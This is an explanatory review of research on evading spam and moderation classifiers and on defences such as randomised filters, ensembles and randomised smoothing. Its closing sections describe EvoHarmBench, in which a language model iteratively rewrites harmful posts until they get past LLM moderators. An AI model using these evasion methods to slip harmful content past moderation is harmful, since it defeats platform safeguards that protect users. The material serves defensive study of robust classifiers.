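The attacker repeats both steps until neither shortens the list. Suppose the spam is "cheap pills click" and the legitimate message is "meeting regards", which scores −2.6 in the toy filter. The two messages differ by five changes, with three words removed and two added. Restoring "click", "cheap" and "pills" one after another raises the score to 1.9, which still passes. The filter would block the message if the attacker then removed "meeting" or "regards", or replaced both with any one disguised word. After eight test messages, the attacker has found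 an evasion with two changes, the smallest number possible.

Lowd and Meek prove that this search never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of tests grows at a manageable rate with the size of the vocabulary. If an evasion with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would lower the score more than the two least useful changes on the current list combined, so the second step would have found a replacement for those two.

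An attacker can evade the filter without learning its weights, so hiding them does not necessarily protect it. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

They ran an optimised version of the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, using the two Hotmail filters from their good-word experiments. This search tailors the changes to a single message, whereas the First-N and Best-N searches produce lists of words for use in any spam.

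| Words the attacker could try | Filter | Median changes | Median tests | Most tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
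| 1,000 random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of the evasions used at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst used 50% more. The table leaves out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs that failed at the start because swapping words in the body of the two emails never changed the verdict. An attacker could try again with another pair of emails.

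The last two rows are relevant to whether hiding the features helps. Against the maximum entropy filter, an attacker who knew only 1,000 random English words, out of nearly 290,000 features, needed just two more changes than an attacker with the whole dictionary. This difference slightly understates the value of hiding features, because Lowd and Meek included only words that the filter used, and a real attacker would waste some tests on words with no weight.

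The number of tests is a bigger obstacle. If a mail service allowed 50 test messages a day per account, the median search of 9,000 tests would take one account about six months. But Lowd and Meek suggest running the tests in parallel, and 180 accounts could send all 9,000 in a day. Delaying each verdict by an hour would slow the search only where one test depends on the result of another.

### Copying a secret filter

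An attacker can also train a surrogate for the filter and look for evasions against the surrogate. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that an attacker can in principle do this for any filter the defender could train efficiently, linear or not, by collecting the filter's labels for ordinary mail and training on them with the defender's method.

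The attacker has an easier task than the defender. The defender has to fit a filter to people's judgements of spam, and there may be no filter of the chosen type that matches them exactly. The attacker only has to fit a filter's decisions, which at least one filter of the right type matches perfectly. In tests on the Enron emails, the results broadly agreed with the theory, more closely for an SVM than for naive Bayes. Vorobeychik and Li attribute this difference to the SVM being the more effective method, and therefore also better at copying a filter.

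The proof assumes plenty of data and measures how well the copy agrees with the original on ordinary mail. An attacker needs the copy to agree with the original on altered messages, which may be harder. A rough copy was still enough for evasion in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, although the attacker there knew which words the filter used.

Withholding verdicts doesn't prevent an attacker from copying the classifier either, because they can train a less exact copy on public mail that people have already labelled.

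### A different decision rule for each message

Randomisation keeps part of the defence secret even if its design leaks. An attacker may know every filter the defender could use and the probability of each, but not which one the program will draw for the next message.

The simplest version varies the threshold. Suppose the toy filter draws a new threshold between 1 and 3 for each message, with every value equally likely. The pills advertisement padded with "meeting" and "regards" scores 1.9, so it passes 55% of the time instead of always. To be sure of getting through, the spammer must lower the score to 1. But a colleague's note about cheap flights, which scores 1.5 and always passed the fixed threshold of 2, now has a 25% chance of being blocked.

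Lisý (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, analysed random thresholds as a game, using error rates from a network intrusion detector. With random thresholds, a rational attacker had to design less efficient attacks, and the defender's expected losses fell substantially. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, arrive at a defence of similar form, which they also interpret as a random threshold.

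Vorobeychik and Li studied a random choice between two whole filters. Let $\Delta$ be the share of messages on which the filters disagree, and let $p$ be the probability of drawing the first. The attacker's best single copy then disagrees with the defender's verdicts on a share of messages equal to

$$\Delta \times \min(p,\,1-p)$$

This is largest when $p$ is one half, because neither filter is then a better guess. It also depends heavily on $\Delta$, but two accurate filters can't disagree often. If each is wrong on 5% of messages, they disagree on at most 10%, and the attacker's copy is wrong on at most 5%. In their model, an attack on one of these filters would still succeed at least 95% of the time.

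Vorobeychik and Li saw the same effect with the Enron emails. They divided the features into two non-overlapping sets, trained a filter on each, and chose between the filters at random. This made copying considerably less accurate when the filters had little training data. As the training data grew, the filters became more alike and the benefit shrank. Vorobeychik and Li note that better filters therefore gain less from randomisation against a targeted attack.

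Their formula for attack success assumes that the filters disagree about altered messages as often as about ordinary ones. This assumption could be too pessimistic for filters with separate vocabularies, since disguising "pills" doesn't affect a filter that looks only at other words. It could also be too optimistic, because an attacker who knows both filters can look for a message that passes both, and then choosing between them at random makes no difference.

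In their analysis, using the more accurate filter all the time is usually better against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad class of messages instead of one carefully chosen message. They place most spam closer to this case and spear phishing, which targets particular people, closer to attacks on a single chosen message.

### A game in which both sides randomise

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, let the attacker randomise too. Both players choose a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities from which they draw their actual move. The defender draws the filter's weights $w$, and the attacker draws altered versions $x_i$ of the messages. For any particular draw, their costs are

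$$c_{\text{defender}} = \rho_l\,\Omega_l(w) + \sum_i \ell_l(w\cdot x_i,\,y_i)$$

$$c_{\text{attacker}} = \rho_d\,\Omega_d(x) + \sum_i \ell_d(w\cdot x_i,\,y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true label of message $i$. The loss $\ell_l$ is high when the filter is wrong, and $\ell_d$ is high when the filter catches the attacker's messages. $\Omega_l$ penalises large weights, and $\Omega_d$ penalises altering the messages too much. The constants $\rho_l$ and $\rho_d$ set the strength of these penalties. Because the attacker is also penalised for altering messages, one side's loss isn't exactly the other's gain.

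Each player chooses probabilities that minimise its own average loss. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixed strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. The players move at the same time, so the attacker knows the defender's probabilities but not the weights drawn, whereas Li and Vorobeychik's simulated spammer responded to weights that were already fixed. Rota Bulò and colleagues hoped that a less pessimistic model of the attacker would give fewer false positives for the same protection.

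In their linear version, each weight follows a normal distribution whose average and spread are learned in training. They tested it on the TREC 2007 emails with 1,000 words as features, 1,000 training messages and about 2,000 test messages, and averaged the results over five runs. The attacker in the test had perfect knowledge of the filter and changed the words with the largest absolute weights first. Without an attack, all the filters caught nearly the same share of spam at a false positive rate of 1%.

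Under attack, the randomised filter caught more spam than an ordinary SVM, while a filter trained by an earlier version of the game without randomness did not. A filter trained by Globerson and Roweis's method, which also uses no randomness, did catch more than the SVM. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute both improvements over the SVM to more even weights.

The randomness may have helped by evening out the weights during training, much as a penalty on large weights would. In their formulas, a large weight on a word that the attacker varies makes the message's score more variable, which raises the defender's expected loss. The test attacker had perfect knowledge, so the experiment doesn't measure what the defender would gain by keeping the draw secret. They leave the role of the probabilities as an open question.

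Attackers may also need to randomise. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, consider an attacker facing a defender with several image classifiers. If no single alteration fools them all, the attacker can choose among several at random, using probabilities that the paper's method computes. A defender therefore shouldn't assume that an attacker will keep sending the same message to a randomised filter.

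### Randomly chosen decision trees

In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang and Chen (2018) tested a random draw against an attacker who saw only verdicts. They used Spambase, which contains 4,601 emails described by 57 features, mostly the frequencies of words and symbols. In an ordinary random forest trained on these emails, nine of the 57 features appeared in at least 80 of the 100 trees, so changing a few features could affect most of the votes.

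During training, their defence makes the trees less likely to use features that, if altered, would most easily turn a "spam" verdict into a "legitimate" one. It then sorts the trees into 10 groups so that trees in different groups have few features in common. For each new email, it draws five trees from every group, and those 50 vote on the verdict.

The simulated attacker took a spam email and set randomly chosen features, one at a time, to their average values in legitimate mail until the email passed, then recorded the last feature changed. After doing this with 50 emails, the attacker ranked the features by how often each was the last one changed and used that order to modify other spam.

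| | Ordinary random forest | Reweighted trees with random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success with up to 4 changes | 64% | 35% |
| Average changes needed with no limit | 4.1 | 8.9 |

The defence therefore prevented a little under half of the successful evasions. It caught nearly as much unaltered spam as the ordinary forest, and both had false positive rates below 10%. That limit is loose, and because the rate wasn't fixed, the figures don't show exactly what share of evasions the defence prevented.

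It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the random draw, because reweighting the features improved robustness on its own and adding the draw improved it further. Yang and Chen's attacker never sent the same email twice to average out the randomness, so a single lucky draw could put a useless feature on the list.

### Averaging out the noise

Repetition is the main objection to random verdicts. Suppose a filter reverses its verdict on 20% of messages, chosen at random. An attacker sends the same test message $n$ times, with $n$ odd, and goes by the majority. The majority is wrong with probability

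$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{\,n-k}$$

| Copies sent | Chance that the majority misleads the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 9 | 2% |
| 15 | 0.4% |
| 25 | 0.04% |

The attacker can stop as soon as eight verdicts agree, which takes about 10 copies on average instead of 15. Lowd and Meek's median search of 9,000 tests would then require about 90,000 copies. Nearly 40 of the 9,000 answers would still be wrong, but the attacker could recheck the words that matter most.

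The operator has to accept the noise on every message. If the filter normally catches 95% of spam and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail, randomly reversing a fifth of its decisions lowers the share of spam caught to 77% and raises the share of legitimate mail blocked to nearly 21%. Even a spammer who learns nothing about the filter gets at least a fifth of the spam through unaltered.

Reversing only borderline verdicts would do less damage, but it can reveal more than a fixed rule. With the random threshold between 1 and 3, a message that scores 2.5 passes 25% of the time and one that scores 1.9 passes 55% of the time. An attacker who sends about 100 copies of each can estimate these rates to within roughly 10 percentage points and work out approximate scores. With a fixed threshold, the attacker would have learned only that the first message was blocked and the second passed.

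The operator could prevent simple averaging by always giving the same text the same random verdict. The attacker would then have to make each copy slightly different, for example with a new order number, and hope the change doesn't affect the score.

### When random decisions help

Randomness helps more when the attacker can send only a few test messages. With 300 messages, an attacker can test 300 variants against a fixed filter, but only 20 against a randomised one if each variant has to be sent 15 times. The limit has to apply to the attacker and not just to each account, so its effectiveness depends on how much new accounts cost. It also has to be low, because the attack that relied on layout and emphasis needed at most three tries per message.

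Repeating a test may also expose the attacker. Fifteen nearly identical messages from new accounts are easy to spot, and if the attacker varies them to avoid notice, the results are harder to compare. An operator who recognises a test can block the accounts or stop returning verdicts.

The filters must also differ in ways that affect evasion. Choosing randomly between two filters that both rely on the word "pills" does little against a sender who disguises that word. If one filter uses the text and the other uses the account's behaviour, rewriting the message fools only the first. But choosing one at random means ignoring the better evidence half of the time, so the main reason to do it is that running both on every message would be too expensive.

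*Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) separates the prediction from the decision and allows the decision to be random within operational limits. Spot checks are one way to apply this idea. Suppose a platform can run a slow, accurate check on only 5% of the messages that pass its ordinary filter. If it chooses them at random, it has a 64% chance of checking at least one of 20 harmful messages that an account gets past the filter. If a failed check closes the account, sending more copies no longer helps the attacker, because each copy is another chance to get caught.

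## Combining classifiers and voting over random copies of a text

An operator who can run several classifiers on every message can combine their outputs into one decision instead of picking one classifier at random. This combination is called an ensemble, and it usually decides by majority vote or by averaging the classifiers' scores.

Suppose three classifiers each miss 20% of altered messages. If their misses are independent, the majority vote misses

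$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

or 10.4% of the messages. If all three miss the same messages, the vote still misses 20%. It can even do worse than its members. If every missed message slips past exactly two of the three, the vote misses 30%.

It may be fair to assume that classifiers miss messages independently when the misses are accidental, but not when a sender is trying to cause them. A sender who tests messages against the combined verdict keeps only the changes that help against the whole ensemble, and so tends to find messages that most of the members miss. To get past a majority vote of three, the sender needs to fool only two. The operator could instead block a message if any one member objects, which would let through only 0.8% of the altered messages if misses were independent. But three classifiers that each wrongly block 1% of legitimate mail could then together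 block up to 3%.

An ensemble therefore needs classifiers that fail on different changes to the text. Using different kinds of evidence helps only if no single kind can decide the result. Some identity checks combine several biometric traits, and impostors have got past them by faking just one.

### Bagging and random subsets of features

Bagging makes the members differ by training each on a random sample of the training messages, drawn with replacement, so some messages appear several times and others not at all. The random subspace method trains every member on all the messages but gives it only a random subset of the features, as in Kolcz and Teo's averaging method. If the members are linear and the ensemble averages their scores, an attacker who knows the averaged weights can attack either kind of ensemble as a single filter.

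Tests on the TREC 2007 emails simulated this attacker. Each ensemble combined 5, 10 or 20 SVM or logistic regression filters, trained on 20,000 emails with 20,000 words as features. The attacker changed the words with the largest averaged weights first. Bagging made both types of filter harder to evade. Random subspaces helped logistic regression slightly, but only with 10 or more members, and never helped the SVM, even when they made its weights a little more uniform. Both methods usually improved accuracy slightly on unaltered mail. Every ensemble still failed completely once the attacker had changed enough words.

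The attacker's knowledge affected performance more than the ensemble did. The performance measure covered false positive rates up to 10% and had a maximum of 0.1. Fewer than 20 well-chosen changes lowered it to 0.08 for logistic regression, with or without an ensemble. An attacker with a partly scrambled ranking of the words needed more than 60 changes for the same drop, and one who picked words at random needed more than 400.

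For SpamAssassin, a filter that adds up the weights of several hundred yes-or-no tests, the results were different: random subspaces improved robustness and bagging didn't. Nine of the tests come from a built-in text classifier and are far more informative than the rest, so ordinary training relies heavily on them. With random subspaces, a classifier in the ensemble that receives few of the nine has to learn from the other tests, whereas bagging leaves all nine available to every classifier. SpamAssassin's developers adjust the weights by hand, which makes the filter less accurate on ordinary mail but harder to evade than one with automatically learned weights. Under heavy attack, random subspaces were about as robust as the hand-adjusted weights. In all these experiments, the ensembles needed extra computation only during training.

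### One network with several heads

The members of a neural ensemble usually have to run separately, which multiplies the computation needed for each decision, and the extra members may add no protection. *SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) compared a single recurrent neural network with an ensemble of five. The ensemble had a higher average F1 on unaltered texts (0.89 compared with 0.86), but its average accuracy under three attacks on three collections of text was lower (24% compared with 27%). The five networks presumably shared the same weaknesses because they had learned from the same data.

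Their own method, SHIELD, replaces only the last layer of a trained network. Five small classifiers, or heads, take its place and receive the same internal description of the text. The output is

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \alpha_j\,w_j\,\tilde y_j$$

where $\tilde y_j$ is the score from head $j$, $w_j$ is a weight that depends on the text, and $\alpha_j$ is a partly random number between 0 and 1 that tends to be larger for heads with larger weights. Training encourages the heads to rely on different words.

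Most attack programs try one change after another and keep whichever lowers the score most. With SHIELD, each change to the text also changes the mix of heads, so the program compares scores from slightly different classifiers. In one illustration, the program picks "pe0ple" when "dirrty" would have done more damage.

Le and colleagues ran 14 automatic attacks on classifiers of film reviews, hate speech and clickbait headlines. Under three of these attacks, SHIELD raised BERT's average accuracy from 31% to 58%, while adversarial training (training on deliberately altered examples) raised it to 45%. Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed. SHIELD added about 8% to the size of the network, whereas an ordinary ensemble of five networks would be five times the size of one.

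The attack programs could query the complete defended model without limit, which made the test harder than a static one. But they were designed for classifiers that don't vary, and none of them averaged out the randomness or targeted all five heads at once. SHIELD also didn't help BERT on film reviews against one program that evolves a population of altered texts. Accuracy under that attack was 14% without SHIELD and 12% with it, although SHIELD did help against two other programs of the same type.

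Le and colleagues argue that an attacker gains nothing by sending the same text repeatedly, because SHIELD chooses the same heads for it each time. If so, SHIELD behaves much like a fixed classifier that is awkward to search. An attacker with a copy of the model could calculate the scores of all five heads directly, but the experiments did not cover this case.

### Voting over random copies

An operator can also get many votes from one classifier by showing it many randomly altered copies of the same message. This is randomised smoothing. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, describe a version called RanMASK:

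1. Train the classifier on texts in which a random selection of words is hidden.
2. For each new message, make many copies and hide a different random selection of words in each.
3. Classify every copy and take the majority verdict.

When an attacker fools a neural classifier by changing a few words, the wrong label often depends on those words appearing together. If words are hidden at random in each copy of the text, few copies contain all the changed words, and the classifier often labels the other copies correctly. Zeng and colleagues built RanMASK on BERT and RoBERTa, which were originally trained largely to guess hidden words.

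The vote also comes with a guarantee. Suppose a message has 100 words, each copy keeps 10 of them, and the attacker changes 2. The probability that a copy contains neither changed word is

$$\frac{\binom{98}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} = \frac{90 \times 89}{100 \times 99} \approx 0.809$$

A copy that contains neither of the changed words is identical to a copy of the original message with the same words hidden, so the classifier gives both the same verdict. The attack can change the verdict only on the other 19.1% of copies. If the classifier labels more than 69.1% of the original's copies as spam, it will still label more than half as spam after the attack, whichever two words the attacker changed and whatever replaced them.

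| Words changed out of 100 | Copies with no changed word | Original vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | over 60.0% |
| 2 | 80.9% | over 69.1% |
| 4 | 65.2% | over 84.8% |
| 6 | 52.2% | over 97.8% |
| 7 | 46.7% | impossible |

With seven changes, more than half of the copies contain a changed word, so even a unanimous vote might be overturned. Hiding more words extends the guarantee, but never to half the message, because even if each copy kept just one word, changing 50 of the 100 words would affect half of the copies. If a sender rewrites 60 words, only about one 10-word copy in 20,000 has no changed word, so the guarantee doesn't help against wholesale rewriting. It also applies only to words replaced or misspelled in place, not to added words.

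In practice the filter receives the altered message and never sees the original, but the same reasoning works in reverse. If more than 69.1% of an incoming message's copies vote "legitimate", the message can't be a two-word disguise of one that the filter would have blocked. An operator could send messages with narrower majorities to a reviewer. (Both arguments ignore the small sampling error that comes from using a limited number of copies.)

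### How many words the guarantee covers

Zeng and colleagues calculated how many changed words the guarantee covered for at least half the texts in a collection. AG News contains short news items on four topics, and SST2 contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

| Share of words hidden | AG News: accuracy | AG News: words covered | SST2: accuracy | SST2: words covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
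| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

Many words in a news item point to its topic, so the classifier can usually work from the few that remain visible. The sentiment of a sentence may depend on one word, such as "love", and a classifier that sees a tenth of the words usually misses it. Short spam messages are probably more like the film reviews than the news, since hiding two words of "cheap pills click" leaves only one to classify.

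The word counts may be somewhat generous. The calculation above assumes that every copy containing a changed word voted correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. Zeng and colleagues point out that some of those copies would have voted wrongly anyway, so the attacker has fewer votes to gain. Their condition is

$$p - \beta\,\Delta > 0.5$$

where $p$ is the original share of correct votes, $\Delta$ is the share of copies containing a changed word, and $\beta$ is how often such copies voted correctly before the attack. They set $\beta$ approximately equal to $p$, which lowers the vote needed in the two-word example from 69.1% to 61.8%. But $p$ is an average over all copies, and an attacker will choose the most telling words. Copies that contain "love" vote "positive" more often than the average copy, so the true $\beta$ can be higher than the estimate and the guarantee weaker.

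Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to predict each label and 5,000 to calculate the guarantee. An operator could calculate the guarantee only during testing, but would still have to classify many copies of every message. When simulating attacks, Zeng and colleagues used 100 copies of each text. At that rate, a service with a million messages a day would need 100 million classifications a day.

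### The 2021 comparison of defences

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested a range of defences against the same attacks, using a BERT classifier on AG News and on longer film reviews from IMDB. The attacks replaced influential words with similar ones and could query the defended classifier up to 50 times per word of text. They could change up to 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a film review, and an automatic measure checked that the meaning stayed close to the original.

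The table shows percentage accuracy before and during two of the attacks. TextFooler takes its replacements from a list of similar words, while BERT-Attack generates them with a language model.

| Defence | AG News: no attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: no attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Training on altered texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
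| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |

FreeLB++ is a form of adversarial training that repeatedly shifts the numbers representing each word to make the classifier's errors worse, then trains on the result. It recovered about 43% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler on both collections, without lowering accuracy on unaltered text or requiring extra copies. RanMASK recovered 25% on AG News and 14% on IMDB. These percentages use overall accuracy, so they are only analogous to the recovered share.

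The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) left FreeLB++ out of its own comparison because of a reported problem reproducing it.

SAFER also combines results from random copies, but replaces words with synonyms instead of hiding them. Its guarantee covers only synonyms on the defender's list. Li and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender different lists, since an operator can't choose a spammer's vocabulary. When they let SAFER use the attacker's list, its accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack rose from 31.8% to 46.6%.

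### Voting can hide the scores

The table's results for SAFER and RanMASK come from averaging the classifier's scores over all the copies (100 for AG News and 16 for IMDB). When Li and colleagues counted votes instead, SAFER's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. Accuracy for one version of RanMASK rose from 21.5% to 68.6%, even though it hid only 5% of the words.

Li and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the loss of useful feedback. TextFooler looks for replacements that each lower the score a little. If nearly all copies vote the same way, a replacement may weaken the classifier's confidence without changing any votes, and the program stops trying to replace that word. Voting therefore works partly like withholding scores. An attacker who searches using verdicts alone, as Lowd and Meek's did, might succeed far more often than TextFooler. Li and colleagues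 knew of no effective attack on voting ensembles, so they recommend averaging the scores when testing a defence.

The attack programs in this comparison could query the complete ensemble, but they were standard ones that did not account for its randomness. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested RanMASK against another attack, MAYA, which lowered RanMASK's accuracy on AG News to 19.8%. MAYA succeeded on 78% of the texts it tried, after about 200 queries on average. The paper also found that RanMASK lost more accuracy on unattacked texts than other defences did and needed careful tuning of how many words to hide.

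Moon and colleagues had better results with a method that chooses which words to hide. Their classifier, RSMI, adds random noise inside the network and hides words that have an unusually large influence on the verdict, since an attacker is likely to have changed those. To save computation, it first takes a few votes. If there is no clear majority, it makes more copies with different influential words hidden.

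On IMDB reviews, RSMI averaged 65.1% accuracy under three attacks, compared with 11.3% for ordinary BERT and 31.0% for SAFER. RSMI recovered about 68% of the accuracy BERT lost to the attacks, and accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly, from 90.6% to 92.2%. The attacks needed more queries, averaging 1,567 per review instead of 681. But RSMI also decides by counting votes, so part of the gain may come from hiding the scores from the attacker. The attacks were again standard ones, and an attacker who knew that RSMI hides influential words might spread the changes over many less influential ones.

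### Added, deleted and reordered words

RanMASK's guarantee doesn't cover good-word insertion, because an added word changes the length of the message and moves the words after it. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended randomised smoothing to four kinds of change, each with its own kind of random copy:

| Attacker's change | How the defender makes the copies |
|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | replaces words with synonyms, favouring close ones |
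| Reordering words | shuffles words within groups |
| Adding words | shuffles all the words and adds noise to the numbers that represent them |
| Deleting words | shuffles all the words and deletes some at random |

Each guarantee's radius is the size of the change it covers. For reordering, a radius of 100 means that the distances moved by all the words can add up to almost 100 places. For synonyms, a radius of 200 on a 50-word text would cover an attacker replacing every word with any of its four closest synonyms. Unlike RanMASK's guarantee, this one would hold even if every word changed, but only if the replacements came from the expected list. For added words, the radius is a distance between lists of numbers, so the number of words it covers depends on which words the attacker adds.

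With BERT on IMDB reviews and the lowest level of noise, Text-CRS correctly classified and certified 89.6% of texts against synonym changes, 92.2% against reordering, 90.8% against added words and 91.4% against deleted words. An ordinary BERT classifier was right on 91.5% of unaltered reviews. The certified figures are so close to this that they probably include texts whose guarantee covers only a tiny change. Certified accuracy falls as the guarantee is required to cover larger changes, then drops abruptly to zero. More noise allows the guarantee to cover larger changes but usually lowers accuracy. A spammer could still evade a filter certified against a few added words by adding a hundred.

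Each of these certificates took 100,000 copies of a text. Zhang and colleagues also tested Text-CRS on texts altered by five existing attack programs, using 20,000 copies of each text, and reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. This was a static test, because the programs had apparently produced those texts by attacking an unprotected classifier. An attacker targeting Text-CRS itself would look for changes outside the radius.

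*RobustMask* (2025) applied random masking to text ranking models, which are used to order search results. It replaces the ranking model with a smoothed version that combines results from many masked copies of each text, making it harder to manipulate the ranking by altering a few words. As with RanMASK, the argument relies on the attacker changing relatively few words and the defender masking enough of them.

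## How current moderation models fare when the attacker keeps rewriting

Most of the attack programs in the smoothing experiments replaced single words. A person whose post gets blocked is more likely to rewrite it, try again and keep whatever works. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba used a language model to simulate such people and tested 13 language models as moderators.

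### One strategy for many posts

The collection started with 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each post had got past the platform's moderation before a user reported it. A language model picked out posts that showed signs of deliberate disguise, and professional moderators wrote what each one really meant. The collection has about 1,000 posts in each of five categories: advertising that diverts people to outside contacts, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

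A program sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25, each containing posts with similar meanings and disguises. The simulated attacker develops one written strategy for a whole cluster. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker's model rewrites every post in the cluster according to the current strategy.
2. The moderator gives a verdict on each rewrite and a written reason for it.
3. The attacker's model compares each rewrite with the original and scores how far a reader would still recognise the harmful meaning.
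4. The attacker's model reads the results and revises the strategy. The program keeps the revision only if it raises the cluster's score.

For a cluster of $n$ posts, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,c_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if rewrite $i$ passes the moderator and 0 if it doesn't, and $c_i$ is the meaning score. After 12 rounds, a rewrite counts as a success if it passes and has a meaning score of at least 0.5. Suppose a cluster has four posts. The moderator blocks one rewrite and passes the other three, whose meaning scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The cluster's score is 0.425 and the attack success rate is 50%, because the last rewrite lost too much of its meaning.

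### Results for the large models

The next table shows the percentage of posts that got past seven large models. For the middle column, Jian and colleagues took 1,000 finished rewrites that the attacker had developed against one moderator and tested them unchanged on another.

| Moderator | Posts sent unchanged | Rewrites developed against another moderator | Rewrites developed against this moderator |
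|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 48.7 and 52.8 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 50.3 and 52.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 52.9 and 55.4 | 73.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | not tested | 82.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | not tested | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | not tested | 86.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | not tested | 88.8 |
| Average | 38.4 | | 80.3 |

Rewriting more than doubled the share of posts that got through. For some clusters, testing only the unchanged posts would have missed the problem completely. All seven models caught every unchanged post in a cluster of advertisements leading to social media accounts, but on average 94.2% of the rewrites got through. The attacker's average success rate was above 80% in 139 of the 229 clusters.

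Abuse was the hardest category to get past the models, with an average attack success rate of 62.5%, compared with 89.8% for gambling and fraud and 91.7% for pornography. The gap was larger for GPT-5.5, which let through 46.8% of the rewritten abuse and 97.7% of the gambling and fraud.

The moderators had the same instructions in both conditions, so Jian and colleagues argue that lenient instructions alone can't explain the increase. The instructions may still explain part of it. For advertising, they tell the moderator to block only posts with clear evidence of contact details and to let doubtful ones through. An attacker can exploit this by making the evidence less clear.

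Rewrites developed against one moderator also worked fairly well against others. Jian and colleagues report that the rewrites kept 66% to 73% of their original success rate, but this includes posts that the second moderator would have missed anyway. Rewriting raised the success rate against the second moderator by roughly 40% to 50% as much as it did against the first. A platform that ran two of these models and blocked any post that either one flagged would therefore let through at most about half of the rewrites, until the attacker began developing them against both models together.

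The 80.3% figure has several limitations. All the posts came from Chinese platforms and had already evaded moderation once, so they may have been easier to get past moderation than ordinary harmful posts. The attacker was also scored on the same posts used to improve the strategy, so the experiment doesn't show how well a finished strategy would work on a new advertisement. The moderators judged only the text, whereas a real platform could also check the account's history or close the account after several blocked attempts. Success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so a limit on attempts would have to be strict to help much.

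### Training small models on moderation data

Jian and colleagues also tested three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They fine-tuned a copy of each on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful, covering the same five categories. The attack's average success rate across the three original models and their fine-tuned copies was 91.2%.

| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | After |
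|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

The improvement in Qwen3-4B is probably real. When the researchers repeated the attack three times on 20 clusters, the results for each original model had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement was on pornography, where the attack's success rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%, but on diverting advertisements it rose from 83.5% to 86.9%.

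They conclude that training on a fixed set of posts helps little against an attacker who adapts. This is plausible, but they don't report how many unchanged posts the small models missed before and after training, so it isn't clear whether fine-tuning improved ordinary moderation and failed only against rewriting, or had little effect on either. The training data also didn't include the attacker's own rewrites, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of retraining loop that Li and Vorobeychik used.

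### How much depends on the attacker's model

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the attacker in all these tests. The researchers chose it because it was less cautious than the leading models and would complete most of the rewriting. They then tried two other models as the attacker against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Attacker's model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

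Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts when they were unchanged, and 12 rounds of rewriting with Qwen3-32B raised that rate by less than 3 percentage points. Posts rewritten with GPT-5.5 evaded Gemini less often than the originals.

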